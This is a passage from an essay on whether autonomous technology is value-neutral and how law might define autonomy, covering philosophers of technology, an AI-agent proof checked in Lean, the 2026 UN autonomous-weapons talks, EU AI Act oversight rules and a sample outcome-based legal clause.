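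The closest case to Matthias's gap is when agents work for different people. When an agent ignored a special request in the shared food orders that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, the user who sent the request had done nothing wrong, and the agent's own user might not have known about it. But the operator of a real ordering service could add the block on buying that helped in those simulations, and would have to explain leaving it out. If the agents meet on the open internet, with no service in between, there may be nobody in that position. An insurance fund could still compensate someone who lost money, but perhaps nobody would deserve the blame.

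## Judging whether autonomous technology is good or bad

People may call a technology bad even when nobody deserves blame for the harm it caused. Others answer that no technology is good or bad in itself, because everything depends on how people use it. Philosophers call this the value neutrality thesis. It appeals to drafters, who want to define autonomous technology without first deciding whether to welcome it. But the thesis fits autonomous technology less well than it fits hammers, because the outcome definition covers technology whose outcomes people find hard to control or predict.

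### One capacity, opposite ends

The usual argument that technology is value-neutral is that the same object can serve opposite ends. Miller introduces the thesis in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* with the example of a knife, which can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Since the knife is the same in both cases, the difference in value must come from how it is used.

Autonomous technology can also be used for good or harm. In 2018 Surber wrote that machines able to replace people in some decisions have "an enormous potential for good", and mentioned surgical robots. The same ability lets a weapon choose its own target. Surber wrote that such weapons could spare soldiers' lives and would not act from fear or vengeance, but she warned that they could malfunction and that engineers might become indifferent to victims far away from them.

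A year later, Surber wrote in *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging and converging technologies* that new technologies can be misused "as any other technology" can. She concluded that criminalising them would also limit the good they could do. Neither paper goes as far as the neutrality thesis, since someone can believe that a technology has good and bad uses and still think that it favours the bad ones. Surber also worries about people giving up control and responsibility, a concern that extends beyond misuse.

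The argument that technology is neutral because it can serve opposite ends has the same gap. A thumbscrew can be used as a paperweight, but this hardly shows that thumbscrews are neutral, because an object can have two possible uses and be much better suited to one of them.

### Pitt's challenge

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended neutrality more carefully in a 2014 paper called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reduces his argument to two premises:

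1. An artefact can embody moral values only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify moral values in this way.

It follows that artefacts don't embody moral values. Pitt supported the second premise by asking readers to find the value in the plans for a road bridge. The plans show the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a value. Readers can't find a value in the finished bridge either, because values don't have a colour or a weight as bricks do.

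Pitt also asks whose values an object would embody. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Miller replies that a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share a belief about it, yet its worth is not just one person's opinion. This reply helps more with banknotes and flags, whose meaning is fairly settled, than with the stadium, about which people don't share a belief.

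Heyndels's better reply is that Pitt describes the bridge only as a physicist would. A physicist can measure a hammer's mass but cannot tell from physics whether it is a bad hammer, because that depends on what hammers are for. Artefacts have functions as well as physical properties, and people can discover those functions by ordinary investigation. Suppose a council installs benches with metal spikes. A reporter can read the council's order, talk to the designer and watch where homeless people sleep before and after the benches are installed. If she finds that the spikes are there to drive homeless people away, she has identified a moral value, or the lack of one, from evidence.

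Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one clear counterexample would refute this. His critics can still accept that many hammers are neutral. Heyndels also mentions a weaker thesis, that artefacts embody values which always cancel out, but doubts that anyone could add those values up.

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that carries the value, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The spikes clearly meet these conditions. Armrests that divide a bench into single seats are a less clear case, because they stop people from lying down but also help old people stand up.

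### Values that come from design

The most famous counterexample is in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, which Winner wrote after his 1977 book on technology out of control. He argued that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built unusually low so that buses could not pass under them. This would have kept Black New Yorkers, who often depended on buses, away from the beaches. Other scholars have disputed this history, which matters under Miller's test because the bridges would not embody racism if Moses had reasonable engineering grounds for their height.

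Winner's example of the tomato harvester is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a whole row of tomatoes in one pass. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. He thought the machine's design and cost favoured big growers, however considerately a farmer used it.

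He also thought that a few technologies practically require a certain kind of authority. An atom bomb is so dangerous that even an otherwise democratic state needs a strict chain of command to guard it.

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, put more weight on what designers intend. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if it was designed for that value and using it tends to promote the value because of that design. Their example is a sea dike, whose function of keeping out the sea is hardly separable from keeping people safe, whereas a knife's function of cutting is separate from the good or bad someone does with it. A dike that crumbles in the first storm would not embody safety, even if its designer intended it to.

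This account fits many autonomous technologies awkwardly because it is based on intention. Nobody designed Waymo's taxis to delay ambulances, so by this account the taxis didn't embody any disregard for patients. That seems fair to the designers, but it leaves out much of what worries people about outcomes that nobody foresaw.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, looks instead at which actions an artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. The circumstances matter a great deal. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has argued that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman, but Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would fire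 it sooner or later.

Klenk's approach suits the outcome definition better, because we can assess what a machine makes more likely without knowing what its designers intended. But it could count too many technologies as bad, since every kitchen knife makes stabbing slightly easier. We would have to ask how much more likely the technology makes the harm, and which alternative to compare it with.

Intentions still matter in one respect, because designers decide what a machine does when nobody can direct it. Suppose a delivery drone loses its radio link over a town. Its designers have to choose whether it lands at once, flies home or carries on to the customer, and leaving this to chance would also be a decision. Landing at once may endanger people below, flying home protects the drone, and carrying on puts the delivery first.

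### Kranzberg's first law

In *Technology and History*, the historian Kranzberg (1986) proposed six "laws", the first of which is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He called them truisms rather than commandments. People often quote the first half of this law as if it were the neutrality thesis, which the second half contradicts.

Kranzberg explains that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different places. His main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it after discovering that it threatened birds, fish and eventually people through the food chain. They could afford to because they had other ways of controlling pests at slightly higher cost. India kept using it, mainly against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. According to World Health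 Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500.

Those figures are probably not exact. They imply that malaria killed fewer than one patient in a hundred before the spraying and one in ten afterwards, so officials may have counted cases differently in the two periods. But even a much smaller fall in malaria would explain why India and the West judged the same chemical differently.

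Kranzberg's example of factory chimneys supports "nor is it neutral" better than the DDT example, which mostly supports "neither good nor bad". To stop soot from falling on nearby towns, American companies built chimneys hundreds of feet high. The companies used the chimneys as intended and the towns got cleaner air, but sulphur dioxide from the chimneys mixed with water vapour and fell as acid rain, which polluted lakes and killed forests hundreds of miles away.

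The last clause matters because without it, an official could approve any technology that has respectable uses and then watch for people who abuse it. The clause requires her to also ask what will change when everyone follows the instructions, and what will happen when a million people do so instead of a hundred.

In his half of *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Eric Schatzberg thinks this reading adds too little, because everyone already knows that actions have unintended consequences. He takes the law to mean that technology carries moral values, both good and evil, because it is a form of human action and not just a collection of objects. He contrasts this with Aristotle's view that the value of pottery lay in the pot and not in the potter's work. Schatzberg's idea is attractive, but he admits that it goes beyond Kranzberg's own explanation, which is about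 consequences.

Kranzberg also discussed a remark by another historian, Lynn White, that a new device "merely opens a door" and does not force anyone through it. He agreed that people are free to stay outside, but asked whether those who go in can turn back. People who start using a hammer usually can, but those who start using a technology whose outcomes are hard to control may not be able to.

### When nobody is directing the tool

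The neutrality thesis holds that whether a technology is good or bad depends on how people use it. Using a tool normally means directing it towards some end, as a carpenter decides what a hammer hits. The outcome definition covers cases in which people fail to direct the technology in this way, so it is unclear whose use is supposed to make the outcome good or bad.

A blog post from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, contrasts guns, which make a certain kind of killing much more likely, with autonomous weapons, which "can kill people by themselves". That phrase is too strong, since someone still has to build and launch the weapons. Someone who thinks technology is neutral can therefore reply that launching a weapon is using it, and that the use is good or bad rather than the weapon itself.

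Suppose two relief agencies each send a drone carrying blood to a hospital on the far side of a mountain range, out of radio contact. They use the same model, take the same care and have the same weather forecast. The first drone arrives, and a patient lives. A sudden gust brings the second down on a road, where a driver swerves and dies. One outcome was good and the other terrible, but the agencies did the same thing for the same reason, so the difference can't lie in how they used the drones.

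Accidents happen with ordinary tools too, since the head can fly off a hammer. The defender can rightly say that we should judge each agency's decision by what it could reasonably expect, not by what happened. By that standard, both agencies decided equally well or equally badly. But what they could expect depended partly on the drone, including how it handles gusts and whether it avoids roads when it has to come down. If the manufacturer had designed it to come down only in open fields, the same decision would have been better. So even if we want to judge only how the drone was used, we have to judge its design as well.

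The less people can direct a machine after starting it, the more the outcome depends on the people who designed it and decided where to run it. The view that technology is neutral is therefore least convincing for technologies whose outcomes humans find hard to control.

The thesis also has a practical drawback. Heyndels warns that developers can use it to evade responsibility by blaming the user. Surber feared that people would use the word "autonomous" in a similar way, by blaming the machine. A company could use both excuses. It could tell buyers that its product is only a tool and that they are responsible for how they use it, then tell a court after an accident that the product acted on its own. These claims contradict each other about whether the buyer could direct the product.

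### Three claims about losing control

People who argue about whether autonomous technology is good or bad often mix up three claims. The weakest is that its outcomes may be good or bad. This is true, because people may welcome a result they could not control or predict, but it doesn't imply that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. For example, a drug that cured one patient in a thousand and killed the rest would have both good and bad outcomes.

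A much stronger claim is that losing control is bad in itself, even when the outcomes are good. Surber comes close to making this claim when she objects that people are reducing the room for responsible human action. Suppose a program that nobody can overrule sets a town's budget. Taxes are low, the streets are clean, and the residents would have made worse decisions themselves. Many people would still think the residents had lost something valuable, because they no longer govern their town.

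But people also give up control for good reasons. A bank fits a time lock so that robbers gain nothing by threatening the manager, who is safer because she can't open the vault. She doesn't seem to have lost anything. Surber could answer that setting the lock was itself a responsible act, and that the bank can choose a different lock next week. That answer seems right, but it changes the claim. The objection to what happened in the town is now that the residents had a right to decide something, did not agree to give up that right and cannot get it back. This is a serious objection to some autonomous technologies, but not to all.

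The third claim is that losing control is a risk, and that its weight depends on how much is at stake and on whether people can check the result before it does harm. As a rough sum:

risk = chance of a bad result × chance that nobody catches it in time × harm it would do

Suppose one program translates medicine leaflets and makes a dangerous mistake in one leaflet out of ten, but a pharmacist catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. Then one leaflet in a thousand reaches a patient with a dangerous mistake. Another program makes such a mistake in one leaflet out of a thousand, but nobody checks its work. Patients are equally safe with either program, even though the first makes dangerous mistakes a hundred times as often.

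The sum holds only if the pharmacist stays attentive. It is also a poor guide to harms that nobody could recover from. For example, people cannot average out a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction over many tries, because there would be no more tries after an extinction.

The third claim is the most useful for judging particular cases. It explains why the same loss of control can be trivial in one setting and intolerable in another, and it shows that people could lower the stakes, make the machine more reliable or improve the check. It doesn't replace the objection about the town, since a check on the budget program would not give the residents back their vote.

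### A proof that nobody could foresee

A result that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 shows that an unpredictable outcome can be very welcome. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that it can. The equations can develop a singularity in a finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. Roughly speaking, the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

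About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work. No person could have followed it as it happened. Nor could anyone have predicted whether the agents would find a proof or how it would go, because predicting the argument in detail would require already having the proof.

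The outcome was therefore hard to predict, at least at the level of detail that mathematicians care about. It was not hard to control, since OpenAI could have stopped the agents or kept the result to itself. The run counts as autonomous only because the definition covers outcomes that are hard to "control *or* predict". If "autonomous" implied that something had gone wrong, the word would not fit this run, because OpenAI wanted the surprise.

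The surprise was safe because people could check it. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Cole (2026) reported in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that this took another 17 hours after the search. People can rely on the check without trusting the agents or understanding how they found the argument. They still have to check that the statement in Lean is the real Navier–Stokes problem and not an easier one, but reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. If the agents had made a mistake, Lean would have rejected the proof, and OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power.

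By contrast, if someone released the germ Surber imagined, tailored to kill one person, nobody could check before it spread whom else it would harm, or recall it afterwards.

Even a perfect check answers only the question people use it to answer. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't determine who deserves the credit. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. Correctness can also be the wrong thing to check. If agents designed a new poison, a laboratory could confirm that the recipe worked, but this would make the recipe more dangerous to publish.

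## Writing a definition into law

After an accident, a court can spend two years finding out why an autonomous machine did what it did. But a manufacturer has to decide whether her product needs a licence before anything goes wrong, using only the design, some test results and a rough idea of who will buy it.

People must be able to apply a legal definition before harm occurs, using information they already have. The definition should also apply to new technology, since a treaty or statute may take ten years to change. Delegates in Geneva have tried to define autonomous weapons by what they do. The European Union's AI Act refers to degrees of autonomy. Surber offered no legal wording for the outcome definition, so a drafter would have to write it.

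### Defining weapons by function

For years, states brought their own definitions to the talks in Geneva, so one delegation could consider a weapon autonomous while another did not. A loitering weapon that attacks enemy radars is autonomous under the American directive of 2012, because it selects and attacks a target without further intervention by an operator. British military doctrine from 2017 required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which this weapon can't do.

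In 2018, China proposed defining an autonomous weapon by five characteristics. The weapon had to be lethal, work without human control for its whole task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill regardless of the circumstances, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. The radar-seeking weapon doesn't learn, so it doesn't meet this definition.

Two of the five Chinese characteristics, that nobody can stop the weapon and that it exceeds human expectations, come close to the outcome definition. But hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so a state could support banning such weapons without giving up anything it planned to build.

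Taddeo and Blanchard compared the official definitions in 2022 and thought that their variety made agreement harder, because each led to a different way of handling the legal and ethical problems. They wanted a value-neutral definition so that people who favour the weapons and people who would ban them could argue about the same thing. The Chinese proposal is the kind of definition they wanted to avoid, because it defines autonomous weapons as indiscriminate. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so this definition would make the weapons illegal and settle the debate in advance.

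The expert group came much closer to a neutral wording. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes what the weapon does and doesn't mention learning, understanding or indiscriminate killing. The group changed the draft before adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the new wording in EJIL: Talk!

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
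|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | Weapons and components in a "functionally integrated combination" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| What the system does | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It "is capable of" the same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| What people don't do | No operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks" | No human operating the system intervenes |

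Shortly before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the new text. According to the United Nations' unofficial, machine-generated transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. A drone that can kill people therefore counts even if the army bought it to destroy empty lorries. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the system's design purpose or primary function. This seems wise, because a manufacturer could otherwise sell an armed drone as a surveillance aircraft with a secondary function.

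In den Bosch also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If a crew tells the weapon to attack any tank it finds, the weapon determines which tanks to hit, and the text still covers it. If the crew has picked out a particular formation of tanks, people have determined the group, which seems to take the weapon outside the text. The line may be hard to draw. Suppose a crew identifies six tanks in a wood, but four leave and two others pull in before the weapon arrives. The crew chose the group, but the software has to work out which vehicles belong to it.

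Sari worries mainly about what counts as part of the system. He argues that, under the December wording, a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" may be looser. The chair said that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. These roles can change with the circumstances, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance.

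This could make the definition difficult for lawyers to apply before harm occurs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sari suggests that a sensor might need such a review just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. That may go too far, since the text requires the combination to be capable of the attack, and a sensor alone is not. But a lawyer reviewing the sensor would still have to guess how the army will later combine it with other equipment.

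The functional definition works well for a weapon delivered as a single unit. An inspector can test on a range whether the weapon finds and attacks a target by itself, before it kills anyone. The definition should also stay usable as technology changes, because it applies whether the weapon picks targets with a neural network or with a method not yet invented. Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch said that the description "seeks to withstand the test of time", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The definition does not cover Knight's router or disinformation, because neither is a weapon.

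The December draft refers to outcomes in its rules rather than in its definition. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also asks states to make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. They can do so by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

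The GGE on LAWS defined which weapons the rules cover by their function, and set out people's duties in terms of control and prediction. Drafters of laws on other technologies could do the same. An inspector can observe a system's function fairly easily, but control depends on who operates the system, where and when, and a duty can take those circumstances into account better than a definition can.

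### What states did with the text

The text is not law, and several states made that clear. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates the day before the adoption that he had changed a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons into a duty to ensure that the weapons can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its view that the text's characterization of the weapons is only descriptive. It added that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

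In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate one fell to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and its legal force was left open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate,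 by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which had already criticised the opponents of negotiations, as AFP reported, but the main facts are not in dispute. JURIST also attributed the result to American and Russian opposition, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

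States that want a treaty have a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the 128 member states (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference has to meet. The campaign counted 66 member states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The resulting treaty might well not include the countries that build the most advanced weapons, but it would give the definition legal force in the states that joined.

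### Degrees of autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers most uses of AI but excludes military systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble defines this autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, but provides no scale for measuring it.

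In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. They read the phrase about autonomy as excluding only systems that need full manual human involvement. Even a pop-up toaster would meet that condition, so the phrase does very little to narrow the definition. The main limit is the requirement that the system infers something, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

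Knight's router followed such rules, so it would almost certainly not be an AI system under the Act. The Act treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. But a government could probably repeat Robodebt without the high-risk rules applying to its central calculation, because the averaging was ordinary arithmetic.

Degrees of autonomy are more useful in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These measures have to suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. A more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, so nobody has to decide at which level a machine becomes autonomous.

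But the article doesn't say how quickly people must be able to stop a system or how many systems one person may oversee. Suppose a hospital puts one nurse in charge of forty AI-controlled drug pumps, each with a stop button. The buttons work, and she is trained to use them. If three pumps go wrong together at night, she may still reach the third too late. A lawyer could argue either way about whether her oversight was effective, and technical standards will have to set limits on response time and the number of systems per person.

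Article 14 is more exact about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check whether a police force complies by reading its records.

Nobody has yet had to test what "effectively" means, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

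### A sample clause based on outcomes

If a law simply called a technology autonomous when humans find its outcomes hard to control, many operators would not learn that the law applied to them until an accident happened. Before August 2012, Knight Capital's managers might have said in good faith that their staff could disconnect a faulty router within minutes, since they had no drill that would have shown otherwise.

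Such a law could also reward a manufacturer for appearing unable to control its technology, if autonomy reduced its liability. If autonomy brought extra duties instead, the manufacturer would have reason to claim that an operator can intervene at any time. The law should not depend on what a company says about how much control it has in either case.

A drafter can reduce both problems by treating certain outcomes as hard to control until someone has shown in a test that they are not. The clause might read:

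> 1. This law applies when a device, program or engineered organism carries out part of a process by itself and could thereby cause an outcome listed in the schedule.
>
> 2. The process is autonomous with respect to that outcome unless its operator has shown, in tests observed by an independent inspector, that every team on duty can both prevent and predict the outcome.
>
> 3. A team can prevent the outcome if it does so in all of 20 unannounced tests, each starting when the fault starts. It may use only the staff, equipment and authority it normally has, at the highest workload the inspector considers likely.
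>
> 4. A team can predict the outcome if its written forecasts, in the detail that the schedule requires, are right on at least 95 of 100 trial days.
>
> 5. A test result expires after one year, or as soon as the operator materially changes the process.
>
> 6. Nobody may use this classification to reduce their liability for harm.

The schedule specifies the outcome, and the remaining paragraphs specify the people, the time and the means. The definition includes the word "authority" because a switch is of little use to an employee who needs a director's permission to operate it. The label applies if a team fails either test, in keeping with the "or" in "hard to control or predict".

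At Knight, the schedule might have listed a trading loss above $100 million. The inspector could have let a simulated account fill with unwanted shares without telling the staff why. If the staff had spent half an hour looking for the cause, as they did in reality, they would have failed the test. The inspector would not have needed to know about the forgotten function on the eighth server, because the test starts from a developing outcome rather than a particular fault.

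The schedule is the weakest part of the clause, because the people who write it tend to list the most recent disaster. A regulator drawing up a schedule for driverless taxis in 2020 would have listed collisions but might not have thought of taxis blocking ambulances. Adding "any other serious harm" would cover such omissions, but operators would no longer know what to test, and the definition would again depend on what happened afterwards.

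Twenty successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they look. A team that fails one time in ten will still pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). With 100 tests, its chance of passing them all would be about one in 38,000. But few companies could afford 100 unannounced drills for every team every year, and staff who face a drill every few days may start to assume that a real alarm is another drill.

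The prediction test is little use for rare harms. Suppose a delivery service kills someone on one day in 10,000. A team that predicts "no deaths today" every morning will be right on the other 9,999 days and will pass easily, even though it can't tell when the death will happen. The control test has to cover such cases, which is another reason to require both tests.

The clause also assumes that the system has an operator. If a programmer publishes an AI agent for anyone to download, thousands of people may run copies that affect one another, and no team monitors the combined result. An enemy will jam and deceive a weapon system in ways that an inspector can't reproduce, and armies are unlikely to let outsiders watch. Turkey has already stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

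### Surber's case for not defining autonomy

Surber would have advised against writing any of these definitions. She thought a list of characteristics, such as learning or pursuing a goal, would leave out any that later research revealed. She also thought that pressure to finish the talks would produce a definition based on the technology delegates could already imagine, and that a definition would hide the larger trend of people giving away control. She granted that a definition might help the expert group agree on a code of conduct or on norms for states, but she didn't think this benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

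She proposed binding principles for research instead. Engineers would develop only artefacts whose outcomes "will stay controllable for humans", and an international body would supervise compliance.

Many laws work through general duties. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and no statute lists every careless thing a driver can do. A similar duty to keep outcomes controllable would cover a trading program, a weapon and an engineered germ, and nobody could escape it by arguing that their product isn't really autonomous. It would also make developers think about control while they can still change the design.

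But an engineer who wants to obey the duty has to know what "controllable" means, and she faces the same questions about the outcome, the people, the time and the means as the drafter of the clause. The developer of the housing program can't answer them alone, because the answers differ between the two offices that use the program.

Taken literally, the duty would also forbid too much. It would rule out a spacecraft at Pluto, the bank's time lock, and any program that people can download, since the developer can't recall the copies. The supervising body would have to allow exceptions, and after a few years those exceptions would amount to a case-by-case definition of "controllable" that is harder to find than one in a statute.

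The existing principles that Surber wanted to combine don't settle the matter. Her annex includes the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar principles. Under one of them, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This is sensible, but it doesn't help decide whether someone who has delegated a decision still has enough control over the result.

States have also struggled to accept duties on those who build weapons. The December draft asked states to refrain from manufacturing autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United Nations transcript shows that by the following September the chair had removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

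In 2018 Surber observed that four years of talks had made opinions about "autonomy" more diverse. For weapons, 128 states have now agreed on a wording. The wording avoids the fault she most expected, which was listing the technical features of its day.

The states agreed on a text partly by not giving a general definition of autonomy, the hardest term to define. The text describes what a weapon does without human intervention, so her doubts about the wider concept still stand. In den Bosch called the result a "working characterization", and France and Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty. Delegations can more easily accept a broad description that doesn't oblige them to do anything.

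The lack of a definition did not hold up a treaty either. In a speech transcribed by the United Nations, Russia's delegate welcomed the September report, which contained an agreed description of the weapons. But the delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Ten weeks later, Russia rejected the word "negotiate".
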